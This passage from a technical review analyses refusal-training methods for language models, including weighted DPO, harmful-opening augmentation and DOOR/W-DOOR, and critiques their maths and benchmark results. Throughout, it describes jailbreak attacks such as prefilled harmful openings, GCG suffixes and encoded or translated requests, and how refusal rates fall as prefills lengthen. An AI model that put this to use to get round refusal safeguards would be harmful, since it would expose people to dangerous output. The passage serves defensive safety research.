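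PORT nevertheless improved safety when many labels really were wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained on harmlessness preferences from Anthropic-HH, flipped a proportion of the labels, and measured the share of safe responses. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the share was 56 per cent for PORT and 45 per cent for DPO. With 40 per cent flipped, the shares were 53 and 38 per cent. These results concern robustness to bad labels, so they are weak evidence about refusal pairs that people have checked, such as those of Zhao and colleagues. The main comparison also doesn't include DPO with a larger $\beta$.

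### Methods built for preferences and for refusal

TIS-DPO, D2PO, OTPO, TI-DPO, GAW-PO and the attention method were built for general preferences, and PORT for mislabelled ones. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) designed the weights in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* for safety, but they weight segments of a response rather than individual tokens. The table compares the five methods this section covers in most detail.

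| Method | Source of weights | Resulting weights | Safety tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Ratio of two models' probabilities | Chosen 0.61 to 4.48, rejected 0.22 to 1.65 | Yes, on plain harmful requests |
| Attention | Verdict of a judging model | Average of 1 in each response | No |
| GAW-PO | Gradient agreement | Chosen 1, rejected 0.27 to 0.73 | No |
| PORT | Probability ranks in a batch | 1.11 to 2.02 | Yes, after training on flipped labels |
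| Alignment-Weighted DPO | Judge's harm scores | One for the reasoning, one for the answer | Yes, including 20 jailbreak variations |

### Separate losses for reasoning and answer

Hu and colleagues first tested whether safety-trained models need to reason in order to refuse. They disabled the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat that were most useful for commonsense questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 41.4 to 23.8 per cent, but the share of safe responses fell only from 100 to 99.6 per cent. They conclude that refusals rest on superficial patterns, which would leave models open to harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the harmful requests were plain enough for a model to recognise without much reasoning.

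They then trained base models by SFT on 20,000 examples, 4,000 of them about safety, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The resulting models reason about whether a request is harmful before they answer. In about 15 per cent of the remaining failures, either the reasoning was right and the answer unsafe, or the reasoning was wrong and the answer safe. A single DPO margin can't separate these cases.

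To build preference pairs, Hu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of a set of disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1, and two responses formed a pair if their overall scores differed by more than 0.5. Let $m_{\text{rs}}$ be the margin computed from the reasoning tokens alone and $m_{\text{rp}}$ the margin from the answer tokens alone. The loss is

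$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW}} = -w_{\text{rs}} \log \sigma(\beta m_{\text{rs}}) - w_{\text{rp}} \log \sigma(\beta m_{\text{rp}}), \qquad w_{\text{rs}} = \frac{d_{\text{rs}}}{d_{\text{rs}} + d_{\text{rp}}}$$

where $d$ is the chosen response's harm score for that part minus the rejected one's, and $w_{\text{rp}} = 1 - w_{\text{rs}}$. If the reasoning scores 0.1 and 0.3 and the answers score 0 and 0.9, the differences are −0.2 and −0.9, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.18 and the answer 0.82. In training, Hu and colleagues multiplied both weights by 0.2 for stability.

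The split changes the weights and also gives each part its own shared factor. Suppose that 300 reasoning tokens gain 0.02 nats each. In ordinary DPO with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2, this would lower the shared factor for the whole response from 0.5 to 0.23. With separate losses, the factor for the answer stays at 0.5, so gains on long reasoning no longer saturate the loss before the answer has improved. Within each part, all tokens still have equal weight, so routine tokens in a long refusal can saturate the answer's loss as before.

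The formula for the weights has a flaw in the mixed cases that motivated it. If the chosen response has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning, the two differences have opposite signs and one weight can be negative. With differences of +0.2 for the reasoning and −0.9 for the answer, the weights are −0.29 and 1.29. The negative weight correctly rewards the model for moving away from the chosen reasoning, but that part of the loss has no lower limit. If the differences nearly cancel, both weights become very large in magnitude.

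The weights also depend on how well the judge scores reasoning. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

#### Results by attack and model

They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which rewrites its harmful requests in 20 ways. These attacks change the writing style, add persuasion, encode the text or translate it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the rate for unmodified requests under "Plain". "Reasoning SFT" is the model before Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO).

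| Model | Training | Plain | Style | Persuasion | Encoding | Languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Reasoning SFT | 14.1 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 26.4 | 9.1 |
| | AW-DPO | 8.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reasoning SFT | 13.4 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| | AW-DPO | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
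| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning SFT | 10.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| | DPO | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| | AW-DPO | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasoning SFT | 9.6 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| | DPO | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 3.8 |
| | AW-DPO | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Alignment-Weighted DPO has the lowest average for every model, but most of its advantage over DPO comes from translated requests to Llama-2 and Mistral. These rows don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the DPO models also started from SFT without reasoning and trained on a different preference data set, BeaverTails.

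Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data, with Llama-3.1-8B. The average success rate was 1.83 per cent with ordinary DPO and 0.81 with Alignment-Weighted DPO. About four fifths of this difference comes from the four encoding attacks, which averaged 4.32 per cent with DPO and 0.11 with the weighted version. The standard deviation across these four was 6.5 points for DPO, so one attack probably produced most of the harmful answers. Without the encoding attacks, the averages would be about 1.2 and 1.0 per cent, and on plain requests the two methods tied at 1.82. This is therefore weak evidence that the weighted loss improves resistance to jailbreaks in general. A run with separate losses but fixed equal weights would have shown whether the judge's scores matter or only the splitting of the loss.

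Which model generated the responses seems to matter about as much as the loss. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the weighted loss on pairs from Llama-2-7B, its average success rate was 1.69 per cent, close to its result with ordinary DPO on its own responses. For Mistral-7B, using Llama-2-7B's pairs instead of its own raised the rate from 0.91 to 3.05 per cent.

Hu and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model outside SORRY-Bench, before and after training with their method. The success rate of PAP, an attack based on persuasion, fell from 25 to 1.25 per cent, while the rate for GPTFuzz, an automated attack, stayed at 5 per cent. An attack designed to make the model skip its reasoning raised the SORRY-Bench average only from 0.58 to 0.76 per cent, but this attack supplied no harmful text, so it was a much weaker test than a prefilled response.

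The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Compared with reasoning SFT, the score fell from 51.6 to 48.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 58.9 to 58.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the preference pairs contained only harmful requests, so nothing in this stage of training discouraged needless refusals, and a knowledge test would not reveal them.

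## Training refusals after a harmful opening

Token weights can't make up for training data that contains no refusals after harmful text. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write a refusal partway through a harmful answer, so SFT data contains hardly any. RLHF rarely supplies them either, because it scores the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. Harmful-opening augmentation constructs the missing examples.

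### Building the examples

Each example combines a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The developer draws a number $k$, puts the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the model's response, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. For one placeholder request, three draws of $k$ would give these examples:

| $k$ | Start of the response | What the model learns to write next |
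|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | I cannot help with that. |
| 3 | [first 3 tokens of the harmful answer] | I cannot help with that. |
| 40 | [first 40 tokens of the harmful answer] | I cannot help with that. |

The text is often incoherent, because the refusal interrupts a sentence. With SFT, the loss for one example is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{\le k})$$

where $y^-_{\le k}$ is the harmful opening. Only the refusal's tokens add to the loss. If the opening's tokens did too, training would also make the model more likely to begin a harmful answer by itself.

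Qi and colleagues set $k$ to zero half the time, which kept ordinary refusals in the training data, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They had 256 sets of request, answer and refusal, so one pass through the data contained about 128 harmful openings, or just over one of each length on average. Llama-2-7B-Chat's original training pipeline wasn't public, so they fine-tuned the released model, which had already had safety training. The refusal loss had a weight of 0.2, and an SFT loss on harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set had a weight of 0.8. The original model had written the answers to those instructions, so the SFT loss discouraged changes in its ordinary behaviour.

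Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same recipe. They draw $k$ uniformly from 1 to a fixed limit and also mix in Alpaca examples.

### Training the turn at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced decoupled refusal training in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024). As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, the method trains models to move from unsafe to safe text at any point in the output. Qi and colleagues' method trains this turn at one position per example, whereas decoupled refusal training does so at every position of the harmful answer. In its simplest form, this adds the loss

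$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_1 \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

where $y^+_1$ is the refusal's first token and $T$ is the length of the harmful answer. The extra computation is small, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in a single pass.

Training the model to turn to a refusal at every position also changes each token's share of the gradient. In the 60-token refusal from earlier, a return token with probability 0.001 contributes about 14 per cent of the gradient. Repeating that example with other openings leaves the share the same, because each repeat includes the 59 routine tokens. The sum above has no routine tokens, so with a harmful answer of 100 tokens it would raise the return token's share to about 94 per cent for as long as the token stays improbable. Decoupled refusal training is therefore partly a form of token weighting, although it upweights only the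 refusal's first token. It should work better with refusals that start with "Sorry" than with ones that start with "I", because "I" can also begin a compliant sentence.

### What the openings add

The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Qi and colleagues measured before and after training on harmful openings. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | After training |
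|---|---|---|
| Prefilled response, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilled response, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model became much safer even after harmful openings of five tokens. Only about six examples in each training pass had openings that short, so the model evidently learned something more general than a separate response to each length. The gain against GCG attacks was smaller. General usefulness fell slightly, as the model's AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

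This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harmful openings from that of the additional refusal training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* separates them by using the same safety data to train one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals and another on refusals after 50-token harmful openings. With a 25-token harmful opening, the attack success rate was 75.3 per cent for the first copy and 3.8 per cent for the second, so more training on plain refusals didn't teach the model to break off a harmful answer. The benefit of training with harmful openings transferred only in part to harmful text placed elsewhere in the response, where the rates were 76.6 and 18.4 per cent.

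Zhao and colleagues ran a similar ablation for several losses, training models with and without harmful openings and testing them on responses prefilled with up to 25 tokens. For the same loss, models trained with harmful openings did much better. The others tended to become more vulnerable as the prefilled text grew longer.

Training on harmful openings helped DPO less than SFT. In the main results for Llama-3-8B, prefilled responses succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time against the original model, 21.0 per cent against the DPO model and 7.1 per cent against the SFT model trained on openings. The DPO model presumably had openings in its data too.

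Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to difficulty in learning preferred tokens, which saturation could explain. Suppose that the return token has probability 0.001 after a harmful opening. With their $\beta$ of 0.5, the shared factor falls to 0.05 by the time the margin reaches 5.9. The return token's probability would then be only 0.36 if that token supplied the whole margin, and only 0.02 if half the margin came from making the harmful continuation less likely. SFT has no shared factor, so at a probability of 0.02 it would still push the token's logit up at 98 per cent of full strength.

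A smaller $\beta$ delays saturation, so part of DPO's disadvantage may come from this choice of $\beta$, which Zhao and colleagues kept the same for all methods that use it.

### How long an opening the refusal survives

Resistance weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested three models trained on 50-token openings. The table shows the percentage of prefilled responses that succeeded, by number of prefilled tokens.

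| Model | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.3 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The rates at 100 tokens are still far below the 84.3 per cent for the Llama-2 copy trained on plain refusals. For Llama-3.1, the rate rises fivefold between 50 and 75 tokens, just beyond the length used in training. The other two models don't have a similar jump, so the training length isn't a sharp boundary in general.

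In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models' responses with the beginnings of those answers and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. For chat models with no special training, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent.

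They also tested versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. These models kept refusing after much longer openings, but their refusal rates fell steadily as the opening grew. Gemma-2-9B still refused about 90 per cent of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, the rates were as follows:

| Request set | Original Gemma-2-9B | Trained on harmful openings |
|---|---|---|
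| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongReject | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Zhang and colleagues also report a refusal rate of about 40 per cent at 500 tokens with this kind of training, but don't say for which model. They conclude that the training only moves the point of failure deeper and starts an arms race, in which developers train on longer openings and attackers use longer ones in turn. They seem right about the eventual outcome, but a model trained on openings of at most 100 tokens has generalised a good deal if it refuses about half the time after 500. The refusal rates may also understate the model's safety, because they would count it as a failure if the model broke off after the 50-token window, or stopped giving useful harmful content without using a standard refusal phrase.

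Drawing the opening length $k$ from a range may work better than fixing it. After a harmful opening of 100 tokens, Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse about 10 per cent of the time when its training openings had varied in length. It gave a harmful answer 22.6 per cent of the time when they had all been 50 tokens long. This is weak evidence because the figures come from different papers with different measures and training mixtures.

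Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a conflict between ordinary instruction training, which rewards a model for continuing its response smoothly, and harmful-opening augmentation, which rewards it for breaking off.

The model still seems to represent the harm as the answer gets longer. When Zhang and colleagues reinserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79.2 and 93.6 per cent of the time after 500 harmful tokens, with no additional training. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations at that marker detected at least 99.7 per cent of the harmful answers. The information needed for a refusal is therefore still available deep into the response, but in ordinary generation the model assigns too little probability to returning to a refusal, which fits the idea that the return token is under-trained. Reinserting the marker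 works as a defence only if the operator controls how the model runs, so it can't protect an open model that an attacker runs independently.

Training data may not need to contain interrupted harmful answers. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to adopt the values of a fictional, conscientious character. The data consist mainly of answers to personality and values questionnaires, expanded into varied scenarios, with a small number of refusals. The paper reports substantially greater resistance to prefilled responses than with standard SFT. Standard SFT is an easy baseline to beat on this test, however, since plain refusals helped Llama-2 so little. A comparison with SFT on refusals that follow harmful openings would be more informative.

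### Breaking off when nothing is wrong

Because $k$ is random, some openings end before they contain anything harmful. An opening of three tokens might be only "Sure, here is". Refusing is still correct in training because the request is harmful, but the model could learn to break off and refuse after such words even when the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of over-refusal in their weighted method and propose choosing the length more carefully than by a uniform draw. For example, the range could start at the first harmful token.

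Their results don't suggest that the openings alone cause much over-refusal. After SFT with harmful openings, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 40.9 to 39.6 per cent, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 42.2 to 40.0 per cent. The Alpaca examples probably helped, since every token in a harmless answer trains the model to keep answering.

Zhang and colleagues, however, report that Qi and colleagues' training substantially increased over-refusal, including for Llama-2. Their XSTest figure for Gemma-2-9B is ambiguous. They list 14.0 per cent for the original model and 12.8 per cent after training, which is a small improvement if both figures are over-refusal rates. But they also state that they measured the increase over the original model for this kind of training, in which case the rate nearly doubled, to 26.8 per cent.

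### Why token weights need these examples

Zhao and colleagues weight refusal tokens by comparing their probabilities under a trained model and the reference model. On examples with harmful openings, the weights emphasised words such as "cannot" that turn the response back to refusal. Without the openings, most of the weight went to tokens that had little to do with the refusal.

This is to be expected when the reference model already refuses plain requests. In the following invented example, the weight is the ratio of the two probabilities.

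| Token | Context | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | Plain request | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| resources | Plain request, late in the refusal | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| cannot | After a harmful opening | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30.00 |

After a plain request, the ratio for "cannot" can't exceed about 1.05, because the reference model already gives the word a probability of 0.95. A change in style easily gives "resources" a higher weight, even though that word has no effect on whether the model refuses. After a harmful opening, the reference model gives "cannot" such a low probability that its ratio can be high enough to distinguish it from words like "resources".

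Even with the openings, the weights remained noisy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that the reference model had not been exposed to the training data. Their evidence consists of colour-coded examples of individual refusals, which illustrate the pattern but don't establish how often it holds.

The comparison also requires that the trained model has learned to refuse after a harmful opening. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a DPO-trained model, yet they found that DPO lowered the average probability of refusal tokens in that position. The weights can then pick out "cannot" only if DPO raised its probability despite this average drop, or lowered it less than it lowered the probability of the routine words around it.

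## DOOR and W-DOOR: weighted refusal training with unlearning

DPO uses a single margin to raise the probability of the refusal and lower that of the harmful answer, so making the harmful answer unlikely enough can stop DPO from training the refusal. Zhao and colleagues separate the two objectives in a loss called Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which adds an SFT term for the refusal to an NPO term for the harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, multiplies each refusal token's SFT loss by a weight.

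### Lowering the probability of a harmful answer

NPO comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses the SFT objective so that every step lowers the log-probability of the data to be forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon reduces a model's general ability to zero and makes it write gibberish. They attribute the collapse to updates that don't weaken once the model has forgotten the data.

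Their remedy is the DPO loss without the chosen response. If $r$ is the harmful answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = 2c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad c = \sigma(\beta \log r)$$

At the start of training, $r$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.5, so $2c$ is 1 and the update is the same as in gradient ascent. As the harmful answer loses probability, $2c$ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a logistic regression model, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

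In one test on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, the model had to forget a tenth of the authors. Of the methods tested, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining data made the model forget them to a meaningful degree while keeping most of its general ability. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), NPO is now a widely used baseline for unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO unlearns less strongly than gradient ascent but damages the rest of the model less.

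However, the weight $2c$ takes time to slow unlearning. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) measured $2c$ during the first epoch and found most values close to 1, so NPO can harm a model early in training in much the same way as gradient ascent.

NPO also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In the TOFU experiment, the trained model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent sentences in the old format but with wrong facts. That is a good result when the goal is to forget an invented biography, but with a harmful request it would mean a different attempt at a harmful answer. Refusal training therefore needs a term that trains the model to refuse.

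### The DOOR loss

For one example with a harmful opening of $k$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$$

The SFT term trains the refusal after the opening, as in the previous section, and the NPO term covers the whole harmful answer. A third loss, ordinary SFT on harmless requests, protects the model's other abilities:

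$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the harmless examples had four times the weight of the safety data. They used 400 harmless examples, one for each harmful request, and trained for ten epochs.

The SFT and NPO terms both act on the prediction after $k$ harmful tokens, where the model should return to refusing. The SFT term raises the probability of the first refusal token, and the NPO term lowers that of the next harmful token. At the start of training, when $2c$ is 1, their effects on the rest of the vocabulary cancel. This leaves an upward push of exactly 1 on the refusal token's logit and an equal downward push on the harmful token's, as in a DPO pair whose two responses share an opening. At other positions in the harmful answer, NPO works alone and, like the rejected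 half of a DPO pair, mostly shifts probability to other harmful wordings. NPO therefore can't replace the training examples that have harmful openings.

Zhao and colleagues describe the NPO term as removing harmful knowledge, but the loss only lowers the probability of particular recorded answers. Their tests measure whether the model gives harmful answers under attack, and a model could pass them while still having the knowledge.

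### The gradient, derived again

To compare DOOR with DPO, Zhao and colleagues treat each response as one token with a logit $s$ and leave out the harmful opening. The softmax function then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta s(y')\right]$$

where the last term averages the gradients of all logits, each weighted by its response's probability. Inserting this for both responses gives the direction in which DOOR moves the weights:

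$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla_\theta s(y^+) - 2c\, \nabla_\theta s(y^-) - (1-2c)\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta s(y')\right]$$

The gradient in the paper omits the factor 2 that appears in the loss, so it has $c$ instead of the correct $2c$, and $1-c$ instead of $1-2c$. The omission matters most for the last term, which lowers the logits of all responses. The table shows the coefficients at $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments.

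| Fall in the harmful answer's log-probability | Push down on the harmful answer, $2c$ | Term that lowers all logits, $1-2c$ | The same term as printed, $1-c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 nats | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 6 nats | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10 nats | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The term is absent at first and grows only as the harmful answer becomes less likely. If the harmful answer became more likely than under the reference model, the coefficient would be negative and the term would raise all logits. The printed formula incorrectly gives the term half its full strength from the first step.

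Without harmful openings, DOOR and DPO start in the same direction, even for real responses of many tokens. DOOR's first step follows the gradient of the refusal's log-probability minus that of the harmful answer, and DPO's first step follows the same difference multiplied by $\beta/2$. Their directions differ afterwards because DPO shrinks both terms by the same factor, while DOOR shrinks only the term for the harmful answer.

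The factor $\beta/2$, which is 0.25 at $\beta = 0.5$, also affects how fair the comparison between DPO and DOOR is. Zhao and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ for both, so if they ran the DPO loss as printed, the safety data started with a quarter as much influence relative to the harmless data under DPO as under DOOR. AdamW wouldn't correct this, because it rescales the combined gradient without changing each dataset's share of it. DPO would have needed $\alpha = 0.5$ to start from the same balance.

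### What remains of the two claimed advantages

Zhao and colleagues claim that DOOR's effective learning rate for the refusal's logit is always 1, while DPO's shrinks with the margin. The missing factor doesn't affect this claim, but it needs a qualification. The term that lowers all logits also lowers the refusal's, in proportion to the refusal's probability. If the logits could move independently, the net push on the refusal's logit would be

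$$1 - (1-2c)\,\pi_\theta(y^+)$$

This is 1 at the start and approaches the ordinary SFT push, $1 - \pi_\theta(y^+)$, as the harmful answer disappears. The push therefore fades only when the model has learned the refusal. In the earlier 60-token example, the deciding token would keep its full push of 0.95 under DOOR, whereas saturation reduced it to a tenth under DPO.

This advantage comes entirely from the SFT term. Plain SFT also has it, as does DPO with an added SFT term, the remedy that Razin and colleagues tested.

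The corrected coefficient makes it hard to defend the other claim, that lowering all logits acts as regularisation and could help the model generalise to unfamiliar inputs, including new jailbreaks. SFT contributes the logit-lowering term at full strength throughout training, and NPO subtracts $2c$ of it. If lowering all logits were what protected a model from unfamiliar attacks, adding NPO would weaken the protection, and SFT alone should do best. But DOOR resisted suffix attacks on unfamiliar requests better than SFT did, so NPO presumably helps in some other way.

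The formula also describes other responses to the training requests, but this doesn't imply that the model will behave well on requests it has never seen. The term affects those only through what the model generalises from training.

A narrower version of the claim survives, concerning likelihood displacement. To first order, DOOR changes the refusal's log-probability at a rate of

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) \right\rVert^2 - 2c\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) \big\rangle$$

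DPO has the same expression with $2c$ replaced by 1 and a shared factor in front. Suppose the inner product stays at 1.5 times the squared norm. Under DPO the rate is then negative, and the shared factor can slow the refusal's decline but not reverse it. DOOR also lowers the refusal's probability at first, but starts to raise it once $2c$ falls below two thirds. At $\beta = 0.5$, this happens after the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 1.4 nats. Displacement can therefore still occur under DOOR, but only for a limited time.

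### How W-DOOR sets its weights

W-DOOR replaces the SFT term for the refusal with a weighted sum:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^-_{\le k}, y^+_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)} \right)^{1/\tau}$$

Both probabilities in the weight depend on the same preceding text as the loss. In the derivation, the numerator is the token's probability under an ideal model that maximises safety, which Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating with a DPO-trained model. With that approximation, the logarithm of the ratio is a token-level version of the score that Rafailov and colleagues recovered from a DPO model, apart from the factor $\beta$.

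The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The main experiments used $\tau = 5$, which makes them much more even. A token that the DPO model makes 32 times more likely gets a weight of 2, and one that it makes 32 times less likely gets 0.5. The next table applies the formula to the invented probability ratios from the previous section.

| Token | Ratio | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 10$ |
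|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot", plain request | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| "resources", late in the refusal | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| "cannot", after a harmful opening | 30.00 | 5.48 | 1.97 | 1.41 |

In the earlier 60-token refusal, the return token has probability 0.001, and the other 59 tokens each have probability 0.9 and a weight of 1. If the ratio for the return token is 30, its share of the push rises from 14 per cent to 25 per cent with $\tau = 5$, or to 48 per cent with $\tau = 2$.

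This makes W-DOOR a weighted form of SFT combined with NPO, so its results aren't direct evidence about weighting tokens inside DPO. W-DOOR has no margin that could saturate, so its weights don't need to prevent saturation, as they can in DPO. Instead, they change how strongly each token affects the parameters it shares with other tokens, and how much the refusal counts relative to the harmful answer and the harmless data. A refusal token that the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the gradient, whatever its weight.

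### A second change in W-DOOR

The weights may not be the only difference between DOOR and W-DOOR. In the loss that Zhao and colleagues print for W-DOOR, the NPO term is inside the sum over tokens. If $r_t$ is the probability of the harmful answer's token at position $t$ divided by that token's probability under the reference model, the term becomes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \sum_t \log \sigma(-\beta \log r_t)$$

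DOOR weakens its push against a harmful answer according to how much less likely the whole answer has become, but here the push on each token weakens according to that token's own drop in probability. Suppose that training has made each token of a 200-token harmful answer 3 per cent less likely. The log-probability of the whole answer has fallen by 6.1 nats, so DOOR pushes it down at only 9 per cent of the original strength. With the per-token calculation, each token is still pushed down at 99 per cent. The push on a token would fall to 9 per cent only if that token's own log-probability fell by 6.1 nats, making it about 440 times less likely.

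The notation may be loose, since the same formula omits the harmful opening before the refusal, which the paper includes when it first writes the weighted term. But if the experiments followed the printed formula, W-DOOR suppresses harmful answers much more persistently than DOOR, regardless of the weights.

Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR lowers the probability of harmful tokens at later positions further than DOOR does. They think the weighting gives less emphasis to unimportant refusal tokens that also occur in harmful answers, so refusal training interferes less with unlearning. They consider this "deprioritization" the likely source of W-DOOR's greater robustness.

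The weights seem too mild for that. A routine token whose probability DPO left unchanged has a weight of 1, as in DOOR, and only tokens that DPO made less likely have a lower weight. In the paper's plot of average log-probabilities, refusal tokens stay between roughly −1 and 0 for every model shown, so DPO can't have lowered the average at any position by much more than one nat. With $\tau = 5$, the typical weight would still be at least about 0.8. Separate brakes for each harmful token would explain the deeper suppression more directly.

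### What the weights pick out

Zhao and colleagues want the weights to emphasise words such as "Sorry" and "However", along with safety disclaimers. They colour-code refusals by reward, meaning the log-ratio before $\tau$ flattens it, with darker blue for higher rewards. In these refusals, "cannot" stood out after a harmful opening.

If the noise they admit comes from a reference model that has never seen the training data, a token can gain probability under the DPO model, and so raise the ratio, either because it matters for refusing or because that model has become familiar with the text. Using a reference model with some SFT on the same refusals should remove much of the effect of familiarity.

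The shading also makes the weights look more selective than they are. In the table above, "cannot" after a harmful opening has a reward of 3.4 and "resources" has a reward of 0.7, almost a fivefold difference. At $\tau = 5$, their weights are 1.97 and 1.15, which differ by a factor of about 1.7.

### Borrowing weights from a DPO model

Zhao and colleagues take their token weights from a model trained with DPO, although they criticise how DPO learns refusals. This is less of a problem if the DPO model only has to show where a refusal is decided. For example, DPO might raise the return token's probability from 0.001 to 0.03. That is too low for reliable refusal, but the probability has risen by a factor of 30, so the model could still be good at detecting the return token.

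The probability ratio is a less reliable detector when displacement affects that token. If DPO lowers the probability of "However" from 0.010 to 0.002 while raising that of some other opening, the ratio is 0.2 and the weight is 0.72. W-DOOR then gives less weight to a word it was supposed to emphasise. Setting $\tau = 5$ flattens the weights, so such mistakes do little harm, but correct weights also help less.

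### Weights that change the target

It is natural to think of a token weight as a matter of emphasis, which makes the model learn some tokens sooner without changing what it finally learns. For SFT this isn't quite true. Take one fixed context and let $q(v)$ be the share of training examples in which token $v$ comes next. The weighted loss in that context is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\, w(v) \log \pi(v)$$

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the minimum is at

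$$\pi(v) = \frac{q(v)\, w(v)}{\sum_u q(u)\, w(u)}$$

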